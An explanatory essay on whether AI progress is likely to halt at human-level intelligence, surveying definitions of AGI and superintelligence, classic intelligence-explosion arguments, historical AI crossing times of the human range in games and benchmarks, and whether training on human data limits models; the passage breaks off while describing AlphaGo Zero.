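# Why AI May Not Stop at Human-Level Intelligence

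## What stopping at human level would mean

Human-level artificial intelligence is a general AI system about as capable as a median person on most cognitive tasks. Many sources call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and many of the largest AI organisations hope to build it within the next decade. Superintelligence is a general system far more capable than people across nearly all cognitive tasks. In one common picture of the future, AI reaches roughly human level and stays there for the long run, working alongside people as a colleague would, without becoming superintelligent.

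Many researchers doubt that AI will stop at human level. In *From AGI to ASI*, a study mostly by Google DeepMind staff, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) judge a plateau at or near human intelligence unlikely, at least for groups of AI systems that work together. They are much less sure how far past human level AI will go, or how soon, and they allow that today's methods may stop producing gains before AI reaches that level.

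### Three ways to stop

"Stopping" at human level can mean three things. Progress can stall even though developers keep trying to build better systems. Developers can design a system to stay at human level although they could build a stronger one. Or people can agree to go no further, through company promises, laws or treaties, and enforce that agreement. Whether progress stalls depends on computation, data and how hard the research gets. Whether a design limit holds is an engineering question, and whether an agreement holds is a political one, so it's possible to be confident about one of the three and have no idea about the others.

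The philosopher David Chalmers gives a more detailed list of obstacles in *The Singularity* (2010). Some are structural. Higher intelligence may not exist, people may be unable to reach it, or each gain may lead to a smaller one. Others are failures of correlation, where machines rapidly improve at, say, programming, but not at the abilities people care about. In the remaining cases, the ability to build something smarter exists but nobody uses it, because of a disaster, a shortage of resources, a lack of interest or active prevention. Chalmers took diminishing returns seriously but thought that if anything stopped the process, it would most likely be motive, with a human or machine deciding against the next step.

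### Where human level lies

Genewein and colleagues place AGI at roughly the intelligence of the median person and superintelligence (ASI) far above it. An ASI has to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually every task people care about. AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, but it doesn't qualify because it can do nothing else. The researchers say an ASI should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and should take at most a tenth of the time.

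The comparison limits people to tools from 2010 because people become more capable as their tools improve, which would otherwise keep raising the standard for "better than humans." Without this limit, in the extreme case, a group of people could solve any problem by first building a superintelligence and then asking it, and no machine would ever count as superhuman.

A formal measure, the Legg–Hutter score, underlies both definitions. It is an agent's average performance over all tasks that a computer could in principle pose, with more weight on the simpler ones. Genewein and colleagues use the score because it treats intelligence as a continuum on which the median person has no special position, but they don't apply it literally.

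Other authors use different thresholds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, lists several. One is "high-level machine intelligence", which can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. That wording comes from Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's 2016 survey of AI experts, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. Another is "top human-Expert Dominating AI", which must match or beat the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills.

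| Source | Human level | Beyond human level |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | At least as intelligent as an average human ("AI") | More intelligent than the most intelligent human ("AI+"); as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse ("AI++") |
| *Future progress in artificial intelligence* | Does most professions at least as well as a typical person | Greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest |
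| Genewein and colleagues | Median human performance on most cognitive tasks | Beats large, well-coordinated groups of experts on virtually all tasks |

A system that equals the best specialist in every field but surpasses none of them is well above the level of the median person, at the level of the best experts, and below the level of a large organisation. Genewein and colleagues concede that such a system would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their two definitions. A forecast that AI "will stop at human level" could therefore mean that it stops at the level of an average office worker or at the combined output of a research field. These are very different outcomes, and a developer could move from the first to the second while truthfully denying at every step that its system had passed human level.

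Some critics reject human level as a yardstick. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human" is no reference point, since people differ so much in culture, schooling and access to tools, and that people aren't general anyway, because their skills fit a narrow range of tasks. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, also deny that humans are general. Their co-author Yann LeCun is one of the best-known sceptics of the idea of AGI. But they propose aiming for an intelligence that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do. They object to the name "AGI" and the emphasis on generality, but don't predict that AI will stop at human level.

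In *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (2021), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy asks the reader to imagine testing a new AI by having it multiply 317 by 913. It fails, and its makers explain that most people can't do that either, so their human-level AI can't. An AI with this limit would have to be built that way on purpose. Computers were superhuman at arithmetic before they could hold a conversation, and Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start. An AI reaches human level only when its weakest important abilities do, and by then its strongest will be far above that level. Researchers call such a mix of abilities a jagged profile.

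Yampolskiy also draws the much stronger conclusion that the jump from AGI to superintelligence must be instant. He defines AGI as a system that can learn anything learnable, and finds that this is equivalent to superintelligence. His conclusion depends on that definition, which gives no reason to expect that the first system as capable as a median person will be able to learn everything.

The objections to the yardstick make a stop harder to recognise and harder to write into a law, but they don't make one more likely. Chalmers showed that the argument doesn't need a single quantity called intelligence. We can pick a particular ability, such as programming, and ask whether machines will get stuck at human level. Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers speak on the subject and wrote about it for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, complained that the talk never defined its terms or supported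 its premises, though Chalmers's published paper does both.

### Faster, more numerous or better

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to his chapter on them, compares them to the ways a baker can improve, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller intellects working together. According to Leo and Pablo's short encyclopedia entry, *Collective superintelligence*, Bostrom requires the group's overall performance across many very general domains to vastly outstrip that of any current cognitive system, so an ordinary company doesn't qualify. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and thinks much better, in the way that people think better than other animals. It can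 do mental work that people in practice can't.

The forms suit different jobs. Someone who worked at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would be only a little quicker than one. Bostrom thought each form could eventually produce the others. For example, a fast enough mind could use its extra time to work out how to build a better one.

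Not everyone counts faster thinking as greater intelligence. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, called fast human-style thinking "weak superhumanity" and reserved "strong" for something better in kind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would produce any human insight. Chalmers also stipulated that an increase in speed alone does not count as an increase in intelligence, though he added that a large gain in speed with a modest gain in intelligence would have some of the same effects.

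Even if AI became as clever as a median person and never any cleverer, engineers could still run it faster and run more copies of it. Whether it had "stopped at human level" would then depend on whether one compared a single copy with a single person or all the copies with an organisation. But results need not grow in proportion to the number of copies. One commenter on the reading guide reported from an informal count that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000, and concluded that adding scientists now achieves almost nothing. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries.

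### Some terms from machine learning

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks. A network's weights, a very long list of numbers, determine what it outputs for a given input, so anyone who copies the weights has copied the system. Developers set the weights in stages. During pretraining, the network predicts the next piece of text throughout an enormous collection written mostly by people, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Post-training is the work developers do on the model after that. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives scores, and the procedure strengthens whatever led to high scores. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article about an international expert assessment, improvements now come increasingly from post-training.

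Training compute is the computation used to make a model's weights, and inference compute is the computation used to run the finished model. More inference compute can also improve answers, because the model can reason at greater length or try a problem several times. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a fixed level of performance needs. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to match a famous 2012 image-recognition network has fallen about threefold a year, and newer estimates for modern models are about sixfold. Effective compute combines algorithmic efficiency with the physical hardware. In their calculation, hardware performance per dollar grows about 1.5 times a year, spending on hardware about 2.5 times, and algorithmic efficiency about 3 times. Multiplying these gives yearly growth of 11.25 times in effective compute, which they round down to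 10. Ten more years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion.

A ten-billion-fold increase in effective compute does not imply an equal increase in ability, and nobody knows how much ability it would add. Genewein and colleagues allow for anything from linear to exponential growth in what the best systems can do.

Effective compute would still matter if the best systems stopped improving. Even if spending on hardware also stopped growing, better chips and algorithms would make a given piece of AI work at least four times cheaper each year, according to the same authors' conservative figures. A job that costs $1 billion in computation today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They add that the real fall could be smaller, for instance if the most useful work starts to require much larger models. Still, the amount of AI work that a fixed budget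 could buy would keep growing, and collective superintelligence depends on that amount.

### From Good to Humanville

Alan Turing warned in 1951 that a thinking machine "might think more intelligently than we do" (quoted in Wilks, 2019). He added that people should feel greatly humbled even if they could keep such machines subservient by cutting the power. Bostrom (2014) remarks in *Superintelligence* that most of the field's other founders expected human-level machines soon but mostly gave no thought to what would come next.

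I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked in Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War, was writing in the early 1960s about machines that would bring giant strides in medicine every month. He thought human scientists "might have to take a back seat" (Good, 1962). His famous argument appeared in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, those could design better ones still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". People would never need to invent anything again, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

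Good's argument is about what a machine would do once it had far surpassed the cleverest person alive. It doesn't explain why a machine as good as an average person should ever get that far, so it leaves open whether AI might stop at human level.

*Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) asserts that if people can build a machine equal to a human, there is little doubt that they can build a better one shortly afterwards. Vinge also described how he might be wrong. If a brain turned out to be far more powerful than most researchers thought, or if machine intelligence were impossible for some deeper reason, nobody would manage to automate the design of hardware. Progress in chips would level off in the early 2000s, and the world would have very powerful computers in which nothing ever "woke up". He wrote that people would probably see this as a golden age, and that it would also be the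 end of progress.

Chalmers split the route to superintelligence into three premises: there will be AI as intelligent as an average human, it will soon lead to AI more intelligent than any human, and that will soon lead to superintelligence. Under the second premise, AI does not stop at human level. This premise rests on what he called an extendible method, a way of making intelligence that people can easily improve to produce more of it. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't produce geniuses by refining how they do it. Copying a brain on a computer has the same drawback, because a more faithful copy is just more like the original brain. Machine learning seems different, because developers who reach human level with a learning algorithm can improve the algorithm or let it learn for longer. Chalmers saw no reason why that should stop working once the machine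 matched its makers.

Chalmers noted that an opponent could reply that humans are already at or near the limit of possible intelligence, or on a local peak with no easy path upwards. The opponent could also reply that human ability to create intelligence might happen to stop at exactly the human level. Chalmers found neither reply very plausible. Evolution produced human brains recently, and it would be surprising if it had reached the limit just then.

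In a well-known image, Bostrom compared AI progress to a train for which superhuman intelligence is the next stop, a short way past human level, and wrote that "the train might not pause or even decelerate at Humanville Station". CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, quotes a version from one of his talks in which AI takes many years to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach a chimpanzee and more again to reach a "village idiot". A few moments later it passes Ed Witten, one of the most admired physicists alive. This illustrates the claim but doesn't yet support it. The comparison is right only if the gap between the village idiot and Witten is small compared with the progress needed to reach the village idiot, which people can try to measure.

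The predicted dates in this literature have held up poorly. I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before 2000. Vinge said he would be surprised to see superhuman intelligence before 2005 or after 2030. In 2010, Chalmers said he would be surprised by human-level AI within thirty years. Bostrom observed that the expected arrival date had been receding by one year per year since the 1940s. But a wrong date for human-level AI is little evidence about what happens after it arrives, which is the point at issue.

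### The argument in five claims

1. **Nothing halts progress at human level.** Human ability is where evolution had got to when people began to build computers. The methods that carry AI up to that level don't stop working there.
2. **Software lacks the brain's limits.** A human head has to fit through the birth canal, as AISafety.info, an introductory website, points out, while an AI can fill a warehouse. Developers can also copy it, memories included, and give it faster hardware.
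3. **AI can speed its own improvement.** AI research is itself cognitive work. A system that is good at it can help to make a better system.
4. **Limits are hard to build in.** Vinge expected that any rules strict enough to be effective would leave a machine clearly less able than its unrestricted rivals, so that people would prefer the rivals. Chalmers thought that deliberately limited AI might be feasible and even a sensible first step, but unstable in the long run.
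5. **Limits are hard to enforce.** Every advance brings an economic or military advantage, and in Vinge's view a law against it merely ensures that somebody else gets there first. Chalmers once put the matter to cadets and staff at the West Point military academy. Their consensus was that the US government would not try to prevent smarter-than-human AI, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

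Some of these claims could be true and others false, though people often accept or reject them all together. If systems trained on human writing never learn to think much better than the people who wrote it, they would still have the advantages of software, and the result would be human-quality AI in superhuman quantity and at superhuman speed. If AI turns out to be little help in AI research, perhaps because experiments need scarce computing power however clever the experimenter is, human researchers would continue at their own pace, and AI would pass human level later, without an intelligence explosion.

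If one laboratory finds a reliable way to limit its own system to human level, its competitors don't have to use it. A reliable way to enforce a worldwide agreement on such a limit would be enough to stop AI at human level, even if the first three claims were all true. If progress stalls by itself, in the speed and number of AI systems as well as their quality, no limit will be needed.

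## How wide the human range of ability is and how fast AI crosses it

AI would rush past human level, like Bostrom's train through Humanville Station, only if human abilities fill a narrow band of what is possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described the human range as similarly narrow in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). He observed that in everyday life, intelligence seems to run from the "village idiot" at one end to Einstein at the other. On his own scale, he placed the two close together near the low end, with the scale continuing past Einstein.

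Yudkowsky thinks the human range is narrow because all human brains share one design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and perhaps differ by a few small genetic changes, while a chimpanzee's brain is much further from either. He also thinks intelligence could go far beyond Einstein's, because evolution shaped the brain for hunting and for disputes over meat, and people need their full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw Yudkowsky's diagram of the intelligence scale at a conference in 2006 and told him that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

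How fast AI crosses the human range depends on how wide that range is compared with the distance AI has already covered. Suppose AI research advances at a steady pace and takes seventy years to get from nothing to the level of the least able adult. Getting from there to Einstein's level would take about seventeen months if that distance is a fiftieth as long, or thirty-five years if it is half as long.

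*The range of human intelligence*, from AI Impacts, a research project on how AI progress unfolds, distinguishes two meanings of "distance" between levels of ability. One is the difference in performance, and the other is the difference in how hard it is to build a machine that performs at each level. AI can cross the human range quickly only if the second distance is small.

The human range of ability looks wide when measured by performance. AI Impacts cites a 1957 finding that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Yudkowsky could accept this and reply that small differences in intelligence have large effects on output. Without a unit of intelligence that is independent of performance,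 no experiment can distinguish that view from Hofstadter's.

Engineering a more able brain from a less able one could be hard even though human brains are similar. AI Impacts expects people to differ in ability however hard it is to improve a brain, because harmful mutations arise in every generation and natural selection removes them only gradually. Similarly, breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, even if the machine was hard to design. A brain-dead person's brain has much the same architecture as a living person's, but this doesn't imply that the step between them is easy to engineer.

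In *The shape of AGI* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak cites an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost 100 times as much to train as GPT-3.5, although the two are networks of the same general kind. He compares the difference in their abilities to that between a college student and a high-school student.

### Crossing times in games and images

Chess has the best long record because players have Elo ratings. A player rated *d* points above an opponent can expect to win 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the points, so a player with a 400-point lead can expect about ten points for every one the opponent gets. Beginners are rated around 800, and the highest human rating up to 2020 was Magnus Carlsen's 2882.

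AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the first beginner-level program to 1957 and the first program with a rating above any human's to 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902. Crossing the human range took about 49 years. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but a single match doesn't establish a higher rating. By July 2020 the best program had a rating of 3558. Under the Elo formula, it would be expected to score about 98 points in 100 games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak.

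By these figures, chess programs gained roughly 43 rating points a year inside the human range and 47 a year above it. These rates are rough, since the 1957 rating comes from a book that gives no source, and people and programs earn their ratings in separate pools. Still, the human range in chess was wide, and programs showed no sign of slowing down as they passed the best humans.

AI also took decades to cross the human range in draughts. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* estimates that this took about 38 years, from Arthur Samuel's program of around 1956 to 1994, when Chinook became world champion after six draws with Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of illness. Skill at draughts also has an upper limit. By 2007 researchers had worked out how to play perfectly from the opening position, which guarantees at least a draw.

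*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports that Go programs were better than beginners by 1987 at the latest, and that AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. By October, a version that had learned only by playing against itself was beating the May version in 89 games out of 100. AISafety.info cites Go and chess as evidence that AI would quickly surpass the human range, because programs took only years to go from matching the best players to being far stronger. That interval starts at the top of the human range. Crossing the range from the bottom took more than thirty years in Go and nearly fifty in chess.

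| Task | Start of crossing | End of crossing | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957, beginner | 2006, above the best human rating | about 49 |
| Draughts | about 1956, beginner | 1994, level with the best player | about 38 |
| Go | by 1987, beginner | 2017, above the best player | more than 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998, beginner | 2018, strong professional | about 20 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 1996, just below specialists | 2016, level with specialists | about 20 |
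| ImageNet photographs | 2012, untrained person | 2015, trained person | 3 |

The dates for StarCraft, a strategy video game, come from Korzekwa (2020). They understate how long the full crossing took, because the program AlphaStar had beaten a strong professional rather than the best player. The eye-disease dates come from Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, which gives the interval as about ten years, although the first and last systems it lists are twenty years apart. Even the first system was close to a specialist's level, so AI was slow to cross even a small part of the human range.

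ImageNet, a test in which a program gets five guesses at what a photograph shows, is the exception. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports a median error rate of 19% for five untrained people. The better of two trained annotators had an error rate of 5.1%. The program that won the 2012 contest had an error rate of 15.3%, and a 2015 program had one of 4.5%.

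According to the technology-policy blog Freedom to Tinker (2018), the AI error rate on tasks like this usually falls exponentially while the human rate stays fixed, so AI eventually overtakes humans. The time AI takes to cross the human range depends on the ratio between the untrained and trained human error rates. The best ImageNet error rate halved about every 1.9 years from 2010 to 2015. At that pace, falling from the untrained human rate of 19% to the trained rate of 5.1% takes just under two halvings, or about three and a half years, close to the recorded three years.

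One reason for the short crossing may be that hardly anybody practises labelling ImageNet photographs. Some chess players devote their lives to the game, which raises the top of the human range. If as many people competed at ImageNet, the best might achieve an error rate below 5.1%.

The sample of tasks is small and consists mostly of board games. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project, set out to measure how quickly AI crossed the human range on more tasks. It changed course partly because some developers had tested their programs only against experts, which doesn't show when AI reached the lower end of the range.

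Calendar years can also mislead, because the resources behind AI now grow much faster than they did. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, it grew roughly 24-million-fold over 49 years of chess progress. At the tenfold yearly growth in effective compute that Genewein and colleagues estimate, the same increase would take a little over seven years. Including improvements in chess algorithms would lengthen that estimate, but a range that took half a century to cross could take about a decade today.

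### Tests that AI went through in months

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. To write the hardest problems, called Tier 4, mathematics professors and postdoctoral researchers each spent weeks on a small piece of research and turned it into a question whose answer a computer can check. Epoch suggested that AI might not solve some of these problems for decades. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the only problem that no AI had solved before, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

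Between the first and last scores, GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The first and last scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7 in June 2026. Some of the later rise may be due to these changes.

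OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems that Epoch was then using, which could have given its models an unfair advantage. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the other 20, the opposite of what an unfair advantage would produce.

Scores on two broader tests rose almost as fast. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, which covers many academic disciplines, the best score was 8% when Phan and colleagues published it in January 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025, according to Chollet and colleagues in *ARC-AGI-2*. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra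 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

The FrontierMath result is evidence about how fast AI moves through the upper end of the human range in mathematics. AI went from the bottom of the test to the top in fourteen months, but this isn't a crossing in the sense of the table above, because the test starts far above the median person's ability. A median person would score about zero on Tier 4, and most mathematicians would presumably struggle with problems far from their own field. In this upper range, the narrow-band argument now looks much better than it did in chess.

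A high score also means less when a test has no hard questions left. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five AI systems 68 problems that no mathematician had solved, with a budget of $300 per problem and no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. AI had already settled other open problems, including the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI system disproved in May 2026. But developers rarely report failures, so those results don't show how often AI succeeds.

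Scores also depend on the test conditions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the newer puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software and nearly 100% with a custom adapter, according to Brian Buntz (2026) in *R&D World*. On a hacking test, the model's score fell from 100% to 39% when the test no longer included historical vulnerabilities, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the technology company noze. The training data may have included the old vulnerabilities, so the lower score is probably the better guide to how the model would do on new ones.

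No test score measures general ability directly. Benchmarks sample tasks with clear questions and easily checked answers, but much paid work has neither.

### Is there a scale at all?

The technology writer Kevin Kelly rejects the idea of a single scale of intelligence in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog The Technium. He asks readers to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus, which no scientific measure can put in order. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is worse than people at most other things. If intelligence consists of many separate abilities, "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning.

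Kelly is probably right that there is no single scale of intelligence, and the range of AI scores supports this. But his conclusion doesn't follow. As Chalmers pointed out, one can ask about a particular ability rather than intelligence as a whole. Chess ability has a good scale, and programs have passed the top of the human range on it. If programs do the same on hundreds of separate scales, the practical results will be much the same whether or not those scales can be combined into one number.

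His second argument is that every design involves trade-offs, so a general mind can't beat specialised ones at everything. The evidence from recent systems is mixed. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra came first overall, with 166, on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. It set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. One general model was therefore at or near the top in two very different fields. A specialised system can still do better than a general model alone. In an October 2026 trial by First Proof (2026), GPT-6 Astra alone correctly solved 7 of 10 research-level mathematics problems for $36, while ProofCouncil, a system that academics built around the same model to write proofs, solved 9 for $1,888.

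Kelly also asks why humans couldn't already be at or near the maximum level of intelligence. He argues that every physical quantity has a limit, so intelligence should have one too. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) quotes the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who develops this argument better. Small errors in a forecast grow as it reaches further ahead, and past some point extra computation hardly helps. A superintelligence might be little better than a good meteorologist at predicting the weather a month from now.

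Sotala accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason to think people are near them, and he cites political forecasting as evidence. Two psychologists had concluded that long-range political forecasting was impossible after a long study in which experts did no better at it than newspaper readers. In a later tournament with shorter-range questions, the best amateurs, known as superforecasters, scored 0.25 in the first year, compared with 0.37 for other participants, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing. By the end of the second year the superforecasters had reached 0.07, and they were more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead. If people could improve that much with ordinary brains, the typical forecaster was far from the limit. The tournament doesn't show how much better than the superforecasters a forecaster could be.

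### Barak's logarithm and the jagged profile

Kelly objected that the inputs to AI grow exponentially but its abilities do not. Barak agrees and considers this normal. In his account, ability grows roughly with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount of ability. Because compute grows exponentially, ability rises at a steady rate and passes human level without slowing down or speeding up.

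How quickly AI crosses the human range depends on how fast compute grows, and Barak's forecast of that growth looks too slow. He expected the computation available for a fixed large investment to grow tenfold every five to ten years, even allowing for better algorithms. Genewein and colleagues' estimates for hardware and algorithms together imply a tenfold gain in about eighteen months. If ability does grow with the logarithm of compute, AI's ability is growing three to six times as fast as Barak expected, before counting any growth in spending.

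Barak's other prediction, that AI would stay uneven, has held up better. In 2023 GPT-4 did better than the median student across twenty school exams, but it played noughts and crosses badly and couldn't tell when it had lost. Barak expected developers to fix some of these failures and others to persist. In the First Proof trial, 7 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 proofs were correct, but reviewers judged the citations adequate in only 4 of the 10 solutions. The model nearly finished Tier 4 but still had trouble with office software. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer tasks, up from 65.7% for its predecessor.

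Barak concluded that AI would not be a drop-in replacement for human workers, and that firms would slowly reorganise their work around what AI does well. The OSWorld score fits that view but is weak evidence for it, because the score is rising. He also expected AI and people to remain hard to compare for a long time after AGI, perhaps longer than it takes to reach AGI, though nobody can check that yet.

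The narrow-band argument is also consistent with a gradual rise in overall ability. A job involves many skills, and Barak points out that even if AI acquires each skill suddenly, the average rises smoothly because the jumps come at different times. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 could go from 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months while the share of a mathematician's whole job that AI can do rose much more slowly.

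AI passes human level at different times in different skills. Programs passed the best people at chess in 2006, at ImageNet in 2015 and at Go in 2017, and AI is still behind in some skills. By the time it catches up in those, it will have had years to improve further in the skills where it passed people first.

Barak's logarithm gives a rough idea of the size of that lead. Suppose a system's last important skill needs a thousand times as much effective compute to reach human level as its first did. By the time the last skill reaches human level, the first is three tenfold increases in effective compute past it. The wait between the two is three years if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and fifteen to thirty years at Barak's rate. Slower progress lengthens the wait but doesn't change the size of the lead. Developers could shrink the lead by working mainly on the weakest skills, but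 to remove it altogether they would have to hold back improvements in the strongest ones.

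## Whether learning from human data holds AI near human level

Chess programs kept improving at about the same pace after they passed the best players, but they didn't learn chess by imitating people. Today's leading AI systems learn most of what they know from text that people wrote, which gives a specific reason to expect them to level off near human ability. The argument has four premises:

1. A language model gets most of its ability from learning to predict human text.
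2. The better it predicts that text, the more closely its output resembles what the writers would have produced.
3. More computation therefore brings the model closer to human ability, with smaller and smaller gains as it gets there.
4. Developers are running out of new high-quality text, so they can't push further by adding data.

James Betker, who had spent almost a year training generative models at OpenAI, observed in 2023 that nearly all models with enough weights and training time converge to the same point if they train on the same dataset, whatever their design. He concluded that the dataset alone determines a model's behaviour. As for the supply of text, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) forecast in *Will we run out of data?* that training sets would grow as large as the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032.

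Another, more general reason to expect a slowdown is that copying is easier than discovering. For example, many twelve-year-olds can learn calculus, but very few people could have invented it.

A shortage of text could slow progress, but text could run out well before or well after AI reaches human level. Villalobos and colleagues also list ways to continue without more human text, such as having models generate training data or making them learn more from each page. Betker observes that models resemble one another, but this doesn't establish that they converge to the ability of the people who wrote the data. The argument depends mostly on the inference that AI is limited to human ability because it is trained on human output.

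### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Yudkowsky disputes that step in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He asks whether predicting all the text on the internet takes no more intelligence than the smartest person who wrote any of it had. One of his examples is a list in which each entry gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. Whoever wrote the entry "11,413, 101, 113" only had to multiply 101 by 113. A model that reads from left to right gets 11,413 first and has to factor it to predict the rest. If the primes have a thousand digits each, an ordinary computer can multiply them in an instant, but nobody knows a practical way for it to factor the product.

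The same is true of less artificial texts. A scientist writing up an experiment copies the result from a notebook, but a model predicting the paper has to work out the result from the description of the method. A perfect predictor of human text would therefore have to be far more capable than any of the people who wrote it.

No model predicts perfectly, though, and we can't tell from Yudkowsky's point which abilities a real one will learn. Lists of prime factors are rare, so a model that can't factor large numbers predicts the internet almost as well as one that can. Training favours skills that improve predictions across a lot of text, and predicting most text takes ordinary human skills. Learning to predict text doesn't limit a model to human level, but a model could still stay just below that level for a very long time.

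*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that the label "next-token predictor" describes the task a network trained on (a token is a word or part of a word). In the same sense, people are predictors of what they will see and hear next. We can infer little from such a label about what a network or a person can do.

### Outplaying the players it copied

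A model can also surpass its human sources by combining them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this with about a billion chess games from the website Lichess. They trained three networks only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. Each network learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game. Its training included no rules, no view of the board and no reward for winning. To rate the networks, the researchers had them play 100 games each against three strengths of the chess program Stockfish.

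The network trained only on players rated 1000 or below reached a rating of around 1500, and so did the one with a limit of 1300. With a lead of nearly 500 rating points, the first network would be expected to score more than 90 points in 100 games against the best player it had learned from. The network with a limit of 1500 did not exceed 1500.

Zhang and colleagues explain the gain as a kind of majority vote. Suppose that in some position each player finds the best move 40% of the time, and otherwise makes one of six blunders, each 10% of the time. A network that imitates them perfectly will assign the same probabilities. If it also picks its moves at those rates, it plays as well as the players do on average, which can't be better than the best of them.

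But developers can set a lower "temperature", which makes a network favour its likeliest moves. At temperature *T*, the network plays a move that had probability *p* with a new probability proportional to *p*^(1/*T*). In the example, the best move's probability rises from 40% at a temperature of 1 to 73% at 0.5, and near zero the network plays it every time. In the experiment, most of the benefit of lowering the temperature came from a small number of positions where a weak player might blunder.

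Voting removes mistakes that differ from player to player, but it can't supply a good move that the players rarely consider. The researchers suggest this is why the third network did not outperform the players it learned from. A player rated 1000 is something like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but random errors don't explain the gap between a 1500 player and a 2000 player. The researchers add that their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts could not.

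They also prove that a model can outperform all of its sources when each source is good at a different kind of problem. Imitation alone could therefore produce a system that matches the best specialist in every field and makes fewer careless mistakes. No single person is that capable, but such a system would still be limited to what people already know.

### Learning from outcomes

Imitation needs examples of people doing something well. Learning from outcomes needs only a way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. AlphaGo Zero, the version of AlphaGo that learned only by playing against itself, started with random moves and repeated a cycle:

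1. The network takes a position and estimates which moves are promising and who will win.
2. A search program uses those estimates to explore many continuations, and it usually finds a better move than the network's first guess.
3. The program plays whole games against itself in this way, and the rules of Go settle who won.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its first guesses come closer to the moves that the search chose, and its forecasts come closer to the actual results.

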